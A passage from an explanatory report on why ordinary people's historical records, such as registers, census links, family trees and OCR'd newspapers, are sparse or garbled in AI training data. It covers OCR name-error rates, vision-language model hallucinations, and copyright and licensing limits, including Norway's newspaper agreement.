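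An index includes only the details that somebody chose to copy. Ellen's sister probably reported the death, in which case the register gives the sister's name and perhaps her address. But the national death index for England and Wales lists only the person who died, so a search for the sister would return nothing, even though the page that names her is digitized and indexed.

### Where poor people left longer traces

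Poor people are often described most fully in records other than birth and death registers. Under England's old poor law, each parish supported only those who legally belonged to it. When a newcomer asked for help, magistrates questioned them about their birthplace, employers and marriage, and a clerk wrote down the answers. This record, called a settlement examination, can be the nearest thing to an autobiography that a labourer left. Most settlement examinations are in county record offices, and the number online varies greatly by county.

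Court papers can be detailed, but a catalogue may list a case only under the name of the accused. A laundress who gave a full page of testimony about a stolen sheet could still be impossible to find by name.

Land records favour owners, though some include tenants. Griffith's Valuation, a mid-nineteenth-century survey of Irish property, lists the occupier of each holding, and researchers use it in place of the burned censuses. Because it lists householders, it leaves out most wives, children and lodgers. Older deeds can preserve details of ordinary lives by accident. According to Trinity College Dublin, the deeds of one Dublin guild, dated between 1237 and 1778, contain about 800 stories of ordinary men and women, including the arrangements for a funeral procession in 1345.

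Parish registers go back further than civil registers, but they record baptisms and burials rather than births and deaths. They omit many families who worshipped elsewhere, and a baby who died unbaptized may not appear.

### Who gets onto a family tree

People often find these records through a family tree that someone else has put online, and AI systems may too. FamilySearch, a free website run by the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, has a single shared Family Tree that any user can edit. Price and Richins (2023) point out in *Achieving Complete Coverage for the 1910 U.S. Census on the Family Tree* that anyone can find its profiles through a web search and read them without an account, which was not true of the record collections behind them. A system that learns from public web pages is therefore more likely to learn from the tree than from the census.

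Price and Richins found that 72.0% of people in the 1910 US census had a profile on the tree in November 2021, counting both confirmed matches and likely ones that software had suggested. The figure was 79.4% for people related to the head of their household, but only 10.8%, about a seventh of that rate, for the 9.6 million roomers, boarders, servants and others who were unrelated to the head.

The same researchers drew random samples of 100,000 white and 100,000 Black people who lived in families with children in 1910. In 2012, about 30% of the white sample and 2% of the Black sample had a profile. The figures were about 65% and 10% by 2020, and 90% and 75% in 2022.

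Software did much of that catching up. In spring 2021 the researchers' program created profiles for 13.1 million people by copying whole families from the census into the tree. Each new profile repeated what was on the census page, which made these families easier to find but added no information about them. The program skipped some households, including couples whose ages differed by more than 12 years and families in which a transcriber had been unsure of part of a name. The families with uncertain names had about 600,000 members.

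In Tacoma, Washington, hundreds of volunteers added death dates and maiden names to profiles, merged duplicates and attached further records, partly to help the city's African American community see its family history. Of the 77,923 people who lived there in families with children in 1910, 96.6% now have a profile.

Most family trees start with a living person and work backwards, which leaves out people whose lines died out. This loss is hard to measure from real trees because nobody has a full list of the missing people. In *Analysing Biases in Genealogies Using Demographic Microsimulation*, Calderón-Bernal, Alburez-Gutierrez and Zagheni (2025) instead simulated the births, marriages and deaths of a complete population, using Swedish birth and death rates from 1751 to 2022. They then treated a tenth of the people alive at the end of the simulation as genealogists and traced each one's direct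 ancestors through nine generations.

Those trees included only direct ancestors, so no one in them had died before the age of 15. Estimates of women's life expectancy at birth were up to 33 years too high for some periods. The estimated average number of children per woman was 42% too low, because a mother of four might appear with only the one child who had living descendants.

Ellen would be missing from such a tree because the person asking about her descends from her sister. When the researchers added all the children of every direct ancestor, this restored people like Ellen and reduced the error in life expectancy to 0.9 years. Fertility was now 21% too high because childless couples were often still absent. Real genealogists also overlook people, so the team removed every child who had died before the age of five, and life expectancy rose to as much as 9.3 years above the true figure.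 Removing every childless woman raised it much less, to at most 1.5 years too high, so an average can look nearly right even when all the childless women are missing.

Class also affects who appears. In *Representativeness is crucial for inferring demographic processes from online genealogies*, Stelter and Alburez-Gutierrez (2022) compared the men in FamiLinx, a dataset of family trees from the website Geni, with national mortality tables and with university scholars, who stood in for the elite.

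In the German Empire of the 1870s, 30-year-old men in the family trees could expect to live 7.0 years longer than the national tables indicate and 1.7 years longer than the scholars. In the Netherlands, where the trees include a larger share of the population, the men lived only 2.5 years longer than the national figure and 6.6 years less than the scholars. The researchers suggest that the difference arose because vital registration gradually brought people outside the elite into the historical record.

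Long life is an indirect sign of class, because men who lived longer also had more time to leave descendants. The Swedish simulation suggests that this explains only part of the gap, since its trees of direct ancestors showed too few deaths between ages 15 and 40 but nearly correct death rates at older ages. A plausible reason for much of the rest is that genealogists can find a professor more easily than a farmhand.

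In *Using online genealogical data for demographic research*, Colasurdo and Omenti (2024) examined all 86 million FamiLinx profiles. Birth year, death year, birthplace and place of death are each recorded in no more than a quarter of them. The gaps cluster within families. On average, people with a known birth year have more than three times as many siblings with known birth years as people whose own birth year is missing.

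For most of the period from 1751, the family trees underrepresented women and young people and overrepresented men who lived to old age, compared with Sweden's population registers. By 1900, the profiles with precise dates closely matched the real population.

Most of the world has no such check, and few people there appear in online family trees. Colasurdo and Omenti limited their analysis to the 20 countries with the most recorded births and deaths, because the numbers elsewhere were too low to affect the results. Coverage also varies by generation. *Massive Genealogies Distinguish Frontier from Steady-State Internal Migration* (2024) found more profiles for people born between 1920 and 1950 than for other generations, since users of genealogy sites know their parents and grandparents best.

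### Losing people between two censuses

A single census entry shows someone on one day. To follow a life, researchers link it to the same person's entry ten years later. In *Advancing the Frontier for Linking Subgroups in U.S. Census Records*, Haws, Buckles and Price (2025) tested three automatic linking methods on men in the 1920 US census who were already living in the country in 1910. All three worked much better for US-born white men, and for immigrants from Canada and northern and western Europe, than for immigrants from outside Europe.

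| Method | Share of men linked, lowest to highest group | Group furthest behind US-born white men | Its rate as a share of theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Tree (machine learning only) | 13% to 48% | Latin American immigrants | 26% |
| IPUMS MLP | 5% to 58% | East Asian immigrants | 9% |
| ABE (conservative version) | 4% to 33% | Middle Eastern immigrants | 13% |

Part of the gap may exist because census takers in 1910 missed more people in some groups, and software can't link people who were never recorded. But the linking rules cause much of it. Comparing every possible pair of people would take too long, so all three methods first discard pairs that disagree on basic details, including those whose birth years are more than three years apart. Haws and colleagues tested that birth-year rule on links that genealogists had made by hand. About 90% of the links for white Americans passed,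 but as few as 60% did for Black Americans other than children. People who had never had a birth certificate often gave a rounded age, or a neighbour or landlady guessed it.

Places and names cause similar trouble. A man who told the census taker in 1910 that he was born in Austria-Hungary might give Poland or Czechoslovakia in 1920, after the borders had moved. The researchers found 36 spellings of the Italian surname Bevilacqua in the records. A standard method for matching different spellings by sound gave those 36 spellings 23 different codes. To reduce such failures, the researchers used the genealogists' links to build a table that consolidates 1.9 million surname spellings into half a million.

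Those handmade links underrepresent Black men and immigrants. Black men were 9.9% of the population but only 2.3% of the men linked between 1910 and 1920. Immigrants were 13.3% of the population but 6.7% of the men linked. These low shares are compatible with 75% of Black family members having a profile on the same tree, because a profile that software copied from the 1910 census counts as coverage but becomes a link only when someone finds the same person in another census.

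Women are harder for software to follow from one census to the next because most changed their surname when they married. The full Census Tree, which combines handmade and automatic links, contains over 70% of the possible links for men and over 60% for women. Buckles, Haws and colleagues report in *Breakthroughs in Historical Record Linking Using Genealogy Data* that the share linked between adjacent censuses ranges from 69% to 86% for men and from 58% to 79% for women. The Census Linking Project, an alternative that many economists use, has no links for women.

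The genealogists did much better at linking women, matching nearly as many women as men between the 1910 and 1920 censuses (15.0 million and 15.5 million). Families often remember a grandmother's maiden name, and a marriage record usually gives it. A census gives only the surname she was using that year. If the marriage register has burned, or is still closed or unindexed, software may be unable to connect the girl in one census with the wife in the next.

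## What is lost when a scanned page is turned into text?

If OCR software misreads a surname, a search can miss the person even though the page is online, as happened with the funeral notice from Springfield. This is a particular problem for family historians, because OCR tends to make more errors in personal names than in ordinary words, and a name is often all they have to search with.

### From picture to text

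OCR software has to find the blocks of print on a newspaper page, recognize the characters in each block, and put the blocks in reading order. Cargnelutti and colleagues describe how they did this for the Massachusetts newspapers that Boston Public Library and Harvard Law School Library released in August 2026.

They first trained a small image model to draw a box around each block, using 1,020 pages on which people had drawn or checked 47,485 boxes. On test pages, 93% of the model's boxes were correct, and it found 91% of the blocks. Any name in a missed block is lost before character recognition begins. The loss is probably well below 9% of the text, though, because the boxes covered 89% of the average page and most of the rest was margin.

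The team then ran two recognition programs on every block. Tesseract, a free program of the older kind, works mainly from the shapes of the characters. The vision-language model dots.mocr writes the text one token at a time, choosing each token based on the image and the words it has already written.

Another program puts the blocks in order by sorting them into columns according to their horizontal position. It takes the columns from left to right and reads each one from top to bottom. On 723 hand-checked pages, it put 81% of the blocks in exactly the right place, and most of the others were only slightly out of place. About 98% of the pairs of blocks on a page were in the right order (a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, of 0.96). If Ellen Marsh's notice began at the foot of one column and ended at the top of the next, a mistake at this stage could separate her name from the mention of her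 surviving sister.

### What an error rate counts

To measure accuracy, testers compare the software's text with a correct transcription. They count the fewest single-character changes that would turn one into the other and divide by the length of the correct text:

CER = (S + D + I) / N.

CER is the character error rate, *S* is the number of wrong characters, *D* the number missing, *I* the number added, and *N* the number of characters in the correct text. The word error rate is calculated the same way, using whole words.

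If the software turns "Ellen Marsh" into "Ellon Mash", it gets one of the 11 characters (counting the space) wrong and drops another. The character error rate is 18%, but the word error rate is 100% because both words are wrong. "Ellen Mosh" also has two character errors, but both are in the same word, so the word error rate is 50%. *Enriching Historical Records* (2025) reports this kind of variation in real volumes, with errors spread evenly across the words in some and concentrated in particular words in others.

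Neither rate reflects which words matter. Ellen's forty-word notice would be about 220 characters long. Writing "Walsh" for "Marsh" assigns the death to a different family, but it changes only two characters. That is a character error rate below 1%, which most libraries would be very happy with.

Scrambled columns are even harder to score. Beyene and Dancy warn that an error rate can miss them entirely, but this happens only if the test ignores order, for example by scoring each line separately. If testers compare the whole page as one long string, a misplaced column counts as many missing and added characters, so a page with nearly every character right can score very badly. A search for "Ellen Marsh" would still work on that page, so the scrambling mainly affects AI systems that read the text in order.

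### The odds for a ten-letter name

Suppose that every letter has the same chance *c* of coming out wrong, and that an error in one letter doesn't affect the others. The chance that a name of *n* letters comes out entirely right is then (1 − c)ⁿ. "Ellen Marsh" has ten letters, so at an error rate of 2% per letter, the full name has a 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, chance of coming out right. At 10%, the chance falls to 35%.

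| Character error rate | "Marsh" intact | "Ellen Marsh" intact | "Ellen Marsh" with at most one wrong letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | over 99% |
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 98% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 91% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 74% |

The 0.8 chance in the invented example of Ellen's notice corresponds to an error rate of about 2%. If the error rate were 10%, 17 of every thousand notices would end up open to AI developers with the name intact, down from 38.

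The last column shows why many search tools accept near matches. These tools also return false matches. A search for "Marsh" can return "March", which is one letter different and appears constantly in newspapers as the name of the month.

Real errors tend to cluster, because a fold or an ink blot spoils several neighbouring letters at once. In an extreme case, a 10% error rate could make one name in ten completely illegible and leave the other nine perfect, so 90% of names would survive instead of the 35% expected if errors were independent. Clustering therefore leaves more names intact, unless the errors fall mainly on the names.

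When a scanned page is turned into text, surnames are often harder to recover than ordinary words because context is less help in identifying them. If a blot covers one letter of "fun_ral", the only dictionary match is "funeral". But "Mar_h" matches both "Marsh" and "March", and in a list of surnames either could be right.

A language model does something similar with probabilities. Suppose there were a smudge on the first vowel of the surname Prevost in the Springfield funeral notice of 1910. If the smudged letter looks three times as much like an "e" as an "o", but "Provost" is ten times as common as "Prevost" in the model's training text, the combined odds are 10 to 3 in favour of "Provost", which is wrong. (These figures are invented, and the newer transcription of the real notice got the name right.) The likeliest reading is usually correct for common words, but a rare surname is an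 unlikely reading even when it is the one printed.

An experiment with Greek and Arabic shows how strongly vision-language models depend on familiar text. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) shuffled the letters within passages, rendered the results as clean images, and had five vision-language models and two older OCR programs transcribe them exactly. Median error rates rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points for the OCR programs and by 10.5 to 42 points for the vision-language models. Shuffling whole words made little difference to either.

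The researchers note that the models may have been "repairing" the shuffled words, or may be bad at unfamiliar strings of letters. Either weakness could affect rare surnames, though few surnames are as unusual as shuffled Greek words.

### How many names survive in practice

The most detailed recent measurements come from Uruguay's Berrutti Archive, a microfilm collection of more than 3 million pages, mainly from government agencies under the military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Human rights investigators use such records to identify victims, so they need correct names. *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription* (Mariño, Belzarena and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 OCR systems, one of them in two modes, reproduced 5,209 names, dates, places, organizations and identifiers marked in 175 documents from the archive.

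| System | Kind | Error rate, all text | Error rate, personal names | Personal names exactly right | Place names exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 | vision-language | 9.8% | 17.1% | 85% | 91% |
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | vision-language | 14.1% | 35.7% | 59% | 77% |
| Chandra-OCR 2 | vision-language | 14.6% | 33.1% | 59% | 91% |
| Surya | vision-language | 8.2% | 11.9% | 53% | 83% |
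| DocTR | older OCR | 10.8% | 24.1% | 53% | 65% |
| dots.mocr | vision-language | 12.9% | 36.8% | 51% | 87% |
| Tesseract | older OCR | 20.3% | 27.8% | 44% | 65% |

Every system had a higher error rate for personal names than for the text as a whole. This is partly because the scoring treats names listed in the wrong order as misread. The exact-match columns avoid that problem because they measure only whether a name appears somewhere in the output. By that measure, every system except Qwen 3.6 in its standard mode still lost more than 40% of the personal names. The systems did better on place names, probably because there are fewer of them and they recur more often.

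At an error rate of 9.8%, the independence formula predicts that a ten-letter name will survive only 36% of the time, far below Qwen's 85%. The names in the test varied in length, but that can't explain such a large difference. Most of Qwen's errors were on a few very bad pages. In an earlier test on the same documents, reported in *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026), Qwen's average error rate per page was 9.2%, while the median was only 2.0%.

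The reasoning mode had the lowest median error rate of any system in that earlier test, at 1.7%, yet it reproduced only 59% of the personal names. This is probably because some documents are long lists. One had 375 marked items and another only two, so a failure on a single long list can lose hundreds of names without changing the median.

Many of the lost names were only slightly wrong. DocTR often dropped Spanish accents or misread "ñ", and when Mariño and colleagues accepted up to two wrong characters, DocTR rose from thirteenth place to fourth. A search that allows small spelling errors would find many of those names. But the test counted only real names that the software had missed or garbled, so it did not penalize made-up names.

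Qwen 3.6 was also slow, taking 53.9 seconds a page against 0.57 for DocTR. At those speeds, on the same machine, DocTR would take about ten days to process the 1,473,635 Massachusetts pages, and Qwen would take two and a half years. Both would actually take longer, because newspaper pages hold more text than most government memos. For privacy reasons, the researchers tested only models they could run on their own computers. This excluded the strongest commercial systems of 2026, which may well do better.

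Software can sometimes extract information correctly despite OCR errors. In *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (April 2025), Greif, Griesshaber and Greif used language models to extract the details of each entry in historical directories. Gemini 2.0 Flash identified first and last names about as well from OCR text as from a correct transcription, but it did worse on occupations and addresses. GPT-4o did worse with OCR text more consistently. Both models are now old, and directories are unusually regular, so the results may not extend to newspapers.

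### Plausible words that are not on the page

Older OCR usually makes visible errors, such as "Clifford a eyo" in the Springfield notice. Vision-language models more often produce fluent text, so readers have much less reason to check the scan.

Gardella and colleagues count an error as a hallucination if the text is plausible but the image contradicts it or doesn't support it. Under this definition, writing a suitable word where the page has none is a hallucination, while mistaking a faded "e" for a "c" is an ordinary recognition error.

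The researchers found several kinds of error in the Uruguayan documents. Some models added people to readable lists of names. Elsewhere, models replaced one person's name with another's or swapped one country for another, usually where the print was clear. Although the prompt told the models to mark unreadable text as illegible, most of them filled an unreadable patch with plausible words, and different models wrote different words. The researchers present these errors as examples and do not count them, so the study doesn't show how often models add an invented person to a typical page.

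Software that turns a scanned page into text can drop names or add ones that weren't there, and bad scans can't be the only cause. For a family historian, an added name may be worse than a missing one. A descendant who can't find Ellen because the software dropped her from a list may look elsewhere, but one who finds an Ellen it added to a list of passengers or prisoners may put her in the family tree and stop searching.

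*Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches more directly, using eighteenth-century English print. The researchers trained TrOCR, a model built specifically for OCR, and Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, on about 195,000 images of single lines, then tested both on about 10,000 lines from other books.

| | Qwen | TrOCR |
|---|---|---|
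| Character error rate | 0.60% | 1.05% |
| Character error rate, black-and-white scans | 0.77% | 1.46% |
| Word error rate | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| Word error rate, short lines | 9.2% | 15.3% |

Qwen made fewer errors in every category, but some of its errors would be hard to notice. It changed "rigorously enforced" to "merely enforced", which nearly reverses the meaning, and "Groans of the Britains" to "Gentleman of the Britains". It also modernized some old spellings without marking the change, such as "imploy" to "employ" and "Antient" to "Ancient". The examples include no ordinary surnames, but a model that modernizes spelling might also change "Smyth" to "Smith".

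TrOCR stayed closer to the printed shapes. Its mistakes were more often nonsense, such as "Celteze" for "Celtæ", though it sometimes wrote a real but wrong word too. When it lost its place in a line, its errors were more likely to continue through the following words. Vesalainen and colleagues conclude that Qwen's lower error rate may be worth the risk of silent changes, even for careful scholarly editions, if editors know what to look for. That seems reasonable for a book that somebody will proofread, but nobody will proofread millions of newspaper pages.

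The rates for newspapers are also likely to be worse than those in this test. The researchers had already cut the pages into lines, so neither system could miss a block of text or scramble a column. Both systems also did much worse on short lines, which offer less context, and the lines in newspaper columns are short.

Models do not always modernize the text they transcribe. Beyene and Dancy cite a test in which GPT-4o transcribed old Russian documents and 59% of its errors involved characters from the wrong period. They describe the model as imitating the look of an old document at the expense of what was written.

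Training a model on historical material can greatly reduce how often it invents text. For *CHURRO*, Semnani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assembled 99,491 transcribed pages from 155 historical collections and used most of them to train a small version of Qwen. They examined 50 transcriptions from the model before and after this training. Before it, 36% contained major hallucinations and 42% had serious errors in reading order. Given an eighteenth-century Dutch letter that it couldn't transcribe, the model at that stage wrote, in Dutch, "This is a letter." After the training, no transcriptions contained major hallucinations, but 16% still had serious errors in reading order.

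Small errors remained, often in proper names. "Suso" became "Süss" and "Birgittiner" became "Bisittiner". Semnani and colleagues give no error rate for names, so these examples can't be compared with the Uruguayan figures.

A simple safeguard is to run two different programs on the same page and compare the results. Gardella and colleagues suggest that older OCR and vision-language models may fail in different places, though they have not confirmed this. If both programs read "Marsh", the name is more likely to be right, but if one reads "Walsh", someone should check the scan. The Massachusetts dataset includes the output of both its recognition programs, so its users can already make this comparison.

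### Handwriting

Registers, census forms and parish records are mostly handwritten, and handwriting is harder for software to transcribe than print. Semnani and colleagues scored systems by how similar their output was to the correct transcription, from 0% for nothing in common to 100% for an exact match. Their own model averaged 82.3% on printed pages and 70.1% on handwritten ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model they tested, averaged 80.9% and 63.6%.

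| Handwriting in | CHURRO | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 88% | 88% |
| English | 84% | 80% |
| Arabic | 78% | 87% |
| Latin | 71% | 67% |
| Portuguese | 53% | 46% |
| Khmer | 26% | 25% |
| Sanskrit | 22% | 16% |

The measure penalizes skipped passages and text in the wrong order as well as misread letters, so a score of 80% for English doesn't mean that the model misread a fifth of the letters. Still, that score is far too low for an index that nobody checks. Latin matters to family historians because many Catholic registers are written in it. The collection included no languages native to Africa, so the scores don't measure how well the models would read a register in Yoruba or Amharic.

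These scores date from September 2025 and are best treated as historical, because developers have since released much stronger models that probably read handwriting better. Registers may still be difficult, because an entry is mostly names and dates, with few ordinary words to help a model work out the rest. Repetition helps when, for example, a baptism entry gives the same surname for the child and the father, because the software has two chances to read it.

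### Sixteen billion tokens from Massachusetts

The Boston and Harvard project shows how cheap large-scale transcription has become. Its software divided the 1,473,635 pages into 83.1 million blocks. The vision-language model produced 16.3 billion tokens from them, compared with 14.7 billion from Tesseract. Cargnelutti and colleagues estimate that the whole job would cost about $25,000 on rented computers, or 1.7 cents a page. Producing as much text with the leading commercial models would have cost $250,000 to $800,000.

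Scanning a page costs far more than running OCR on it. Virginia's 2026 newspaper grant comes to about three dollars a page, though that also covers work such as selecting the papers. Once a library has the scans, the price of computing is a weak reason to leave bad OCR in place. Boston Public Library has digitized roughly three million newspaper pages but holds tens of millions on microfilm, so most of its collection still has to be scanned.

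Dividing the pages into blocks saved money and avoided some errors. In early tests, vision-language models gave inconsistent results on whole pages, especially dense ones. Other researchers had found that large areas of newsprint could make a model repeat the same word indefinitely. This still happened with small blocks, and the team later filtered out the repetition, but the filter couldn't recover the text that the model should have written.

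The project's vision-language model sometimes produces text that isn't on the page, and it failed to format many tables and headings properly. The program that puts blocks in order assumes a page made of columns, so it handles unusual layouts poorly.

The team also ran a standard name-finding program on the text, which identified 142 million mentions of people. The team rightly calls the results experimental. The second most common "organization" in the collection is "WM", with 455,265 mentions. Most of these are probably "Wm.", the usual abbreviation of William, so anyone who relies on these labels to find people will miss many Williams. "Clinton" is the fourth most common "person", perhaps because Clinton is also a town in Massachusetts.

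The project's technical report measures how well the software found and ordered the blocks, but gives no error rate for characters or names. The nearest evidence is from Uruguay, where the same vision-language model reproduced 51% of personal names exactly and Tesseract 44%. The Massachusetts results are probably better, since the model was reading English print in small blocks instead of whole pages of Spanish typescript from poor microfilm. Checking a few thousand names by hand would measure the difference, and would be worth doing soon because the library hopes the dataset will eventually support AI tools that answer questions in everyday language.

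### Which newspapers the software reads worst

Many companies that build OCR models have little commercial reason to get surnames right. According to Active History's *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (2026), AI developers turned to OCR after they had used up the text available on the web and needed more from printed documents. Some wrong names in a billion words of text make it only slightly less useful for training a language model, but much less useful for an archive's search page.

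The documents developers use to train and test their systems reflect those priorities. Beyene and Dancy reviewed research on OCR and document-reading systems published between 2006 and 2025, starting from 80 papers. They found that Black newspapers were almost absent from the training and test material. Of the 13 major systems they compared, at least five were trained on the same collection of business papers, which American tobacco companies had handed over in lawsuits. None of the seven main benchmarks they examined was designed to include Black newspapers, although hundreds of digitized titles were available.

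To see what such tests might miss, the researchers ran three systems on a page of *The Weekly Advocate*, a Black newspaper published in New York in 1837. Tesseract mistook the lines between columns for text and read straight across the page, mixing poetry with civic reports. Surya got stuck repeating characters. The vision-language model olmOCR 2 replaced some names with invented ones. The test used a single page and had no correct transcription to score against, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. White-owned papers of the 1830s also had dense columns and worn type, but the test included none for comparison.

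Beyene and Dancy also cite an average error rate of 18% for older OCR of African American newspapers in Chronicling America, but they don't say whether it counts characters or words. If it counts characters and the errors are independent, a ten-letter name would be transcribed correctly about 14% of the time.

In Britain, OCR seems to have been less accurate for cheaper newspapers. Beelen and colleagues found many probable OCR errors among the words most characteristic of penny papers. A researcher who took those words at face value would mistake OCR errors for working-class speech. The comparison used older OCR text, and newer models may have narrowed the gap in accuracy.

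Some of this damage is reversible. Beyene and Dancy point to OCR4all, a free system that cut errors by 84% on nineteenth-century Gothic type after training on suitable examples. In 2025 the Library of Congress began running new OCR on its early newspaper scans. A library can rerun OCR on a penny weekly at any time, as long as it kept the images and they are sharp enough to read.

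## What keeps digitized records out of AI systems, and which limits are worth keeping?

Even after a library has an accurate text of a newspaper page, AI developers still need permission to use it. In the invented figures for Ellen Marsh's notice, opening every transcribed page helped more than perfecting the OCR or doubling the rate of scanning. Pages stay closed because of copyright, subscription contracts, blocks on automated visitors, and concern for the people named in them. Some of these limits protect people, while others mainly protect a business arrangement or save a library from working out who owns the rights.

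### Copyright and the missing twentieth century

American copyright in a newspaper issue published before 1978 lasts at most 95 years and expires at the end of a calendar year. Issues from 1930 became free to use on January 1, 2026, and issues from 1931 will follow a year later. This is why the Massachusetts dataset of August 2026 stops at 1930. Cargnelutti and colleagues could use each issue's date to decide whether to include it, without investigating who had owned the paper. They warn that some pages may still be under copyright in other countries.

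The 1930 limit is cautious. An American issue published between 1931 and 1963 kept its copyright after 28 years only if the owner applied to renew it. Few local papers did, so Chronicling America can include newspapers up to 1963. But somebody has to check the renewal records for each title, which is slow for a library with thousands of titles. Congress later made renewal automatic for anything published from 1964 on, so an issue from 1975 that carried a proper copyright notice stays protected until the end of 2070.

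The designers of Chronicling America knew that stopping at 1963 would exclude many important papers, according to the Harvard Library Innovation Lab (2026). The lab mentions the *Navajo Times*, which began in November 1959, partly to keep 6,000 Navajo children at schools off the reservation in touch with home. Only about its first four years fall within the limit.

Suppose Ellen had an American great-niece who was born in 1928, married in 1950, ran a school canteen and died in 1991. Of these events, a dataset ending in 1930 could include only a notice of her birth. Vital records from the decades after 1930 are often closed too. Developers can get recent local news by crawling newspapers' websites or paying publishers, but few of those sites go back further than the 1990s. The period from 1931 to about 1995 is therefore probably the one for which AI systems have the least local news to learn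 from.

British libraries face a different problem, because copyright there normally lasts until 70 years after the author's death, and a newspaper has many authors. The British Library's *free to view online newspapers* explains that the library treats an issue as entirely out of copyright 140 years after publication, which is long enough to cover a contributor who lived for another 70 years. Under this rule, the issue containing Ellen's 1912 notice would be treated as out of copyright in 2052. The notice itself is unsigned, and British copyright in an anonymous work generally ends 70 years after publication, so it has probably been out of copyright since the 1980s. The rule still delays its release because a signed article or letter on the same page might be in copyright.

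Living with Machines' *Releasing content for researchers to re-use* describes how complicated it is to identify the copyright in a work with so many parts. The project still released volumes dating up to 1902, almost two decades past the 140-year rule's cutoff at the time. Libraries evidently have some choice about how much risk to accept.

### What newspapers added to Norwegian models

In late 2023, organizations representing Norwegian publishers asked the government for compensation if AI developers trained models on their material. The culture ministry told the National Library of Norway to find out what the material was worth. The library was unusually well placed to do so because it had digitized almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers ever published in the country.

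For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues assembled a base collection of 40 billion words that left out books and newspapers whose copyright publishers control. A second collection, of 82 billion words, included them. The team trained a model from scratch on each collection for the same number of steps. They then trained copies of the base model further, each on a different part of the copyrighted material. They gave all the models 28 tests of skills in Norwegian, such as summarizing, translating and answering quiz questions.

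| Copyrighted material added | Words, in billions | Average change from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| All books and newspapers | 26.1 | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.52% |
| Newspapers only | 9.0 | +6.37% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books only | 12.4 | +3.22% |
| Fiction only | 5.3 | −1.40% |

Newspapers alone produced almost the whole gain with about a third of the words. Some of the improvement may have come from further training, which the base model did not get, although the copy trained on fiction became worse. The first row is harder to interpret because the team also added more foreign-language text to the larger collection to keep the balance of languages the same.

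The benefit almost disappeared when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, instead of from scratch. In the tests of world knowledge, the Mistral version without the copyrighted material ranked slightly above the version with it. The researchers suggest that Mistral may have already learned from so much text that more made little difference, or that its undisclosed training data may have included similar material.

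These results are from 2024, for models that were small even then. The tests also covered general skills and knowledge, so they didn't measure whether training on the newspapers helped a model answer questions about a particular fisherman in Tromsø.

After seeing the results, some rights holders demanded a new interpretation of the agreements that had let the library share their newspapers. The team had to remove about a billion words before it could release any models. The models performed about as well without that text.

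The library then negotiated with Kopinor, which licenses copyright on behalf of Norwegian authors and publishers, and they signed an agreement on December 19, 2025. Under Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026), the library pays 45 million kroner for 2026, or about 8 kroner for each person in Norway, and the fee rises with inflation. In return, the library can train language models on newspaper text published at least a year before each model's release. The agreement does not cover magazines or the specialist press.

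Publishers can withdraw their papers from future training. Every three months, they can also list articles that the library must delete for reasons such as privacy or defamation. The library can't pass the text to other developers, who would need their own agreements with the rights holders. If withdrawals leave the training text unrepresentative in volume, language, genre or period, the library can renegotiate or end the agreement.

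In August 2026 the library launched new models in its Borealis series, trained partly on these newspapers, according to Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026). Norway paid for these models, which learned from millions of local articles. Anyone can use them under a licence that forbids intentionally recreating the training material, including personal data, and rules out services whose main purpose is to replace the newspapers (National Library of Norway, 2026). This is reasonable protection for publishers, but a family historian usually wants to know exactly what a notice contained, and the licence doesn't let them deliberately use the models to recover that text.

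A separate agreement, described on Kopinor's *national library* page, lets anyone with a Norwegian internet address read digitized books published up to 2005. Authors and publishers also receive payment for this. A collective licence of this kind can cover the decades that American datasets leave out.

### When preventing copying suppresses facts

Developers who train on copyrighted text also look for ways to stop their models from reproducing it. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, pair a strong model, which may have memorized protected passages, with a much smaller one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. As the system writes, it limits how far each choice of token can move from what the small model would have chosen. The probability of each token in the combined system is proportional to

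p_small^w × p_strong^(1 − w),

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that increases as the limit becomes stricter.

In an invented example, the strong model has learned Ellen's notice and gives an 80% probability that she died in 1912 and 20% that she died in 1910. The small model was not trained on the notice and gives 10% to 1912 and 90% to 1910. With *w* at one half, the combined probabilities are 40% for 1912 and 60% for 1910, so the system favours the wrong year. Yet American copyright does not protect the year of Ellen's death. As He and colleagues point out, it protects the way someone expresses a fact, not the fact itself.

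The researchers tested for this problem by having the system write biographies of 183 historical people, grouped by how often each is mentioned. A strict limit reduced accuracy in every group. As the researchers relaxed the limit, accuracy recovered quickly for frequently mentioned people but slowly for rarely mentioned ones. Accuracy also levelled off much lower for rarely mentioned people, because the strong model was already unreliable about them. The researchers conclude that the method may suppress correct but uncommon facts.

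The test probably understates the strong model's accuracy about obscure people, because it counted a claim as correct only if a web search supported it. A true detail found only in a parish register that isn't online would have counted as an error.

The method still did better than the alternatives. Among settings that removed at least three-quarters of the measurable copying, its best accuracy was 53% for the main pair of models, against 44% for the next-best method. How much information about rarely mentioned people is lost also depends on what the small model was trained on. If libraries released more local records openly, developers could train the small model on them, and a larger version of that model might retain some of the names.

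### Subscriptions to pages that nobody owns

A British newspaper from 1860 is out of copyright, but most people who want to read it at home have to pay. McKernan's *free newspapers* (2021) is an account of how this happened from inside the British Library. In 2010 the library agreed that brightsolid, the family-history company now called Findmypast, would scan the library's newspapers, run OCR on them and charge subscribers to search the results. The library would get a preservation copy of the scans, but the company chose all the titles and owned all the derived data, including the searchable text.

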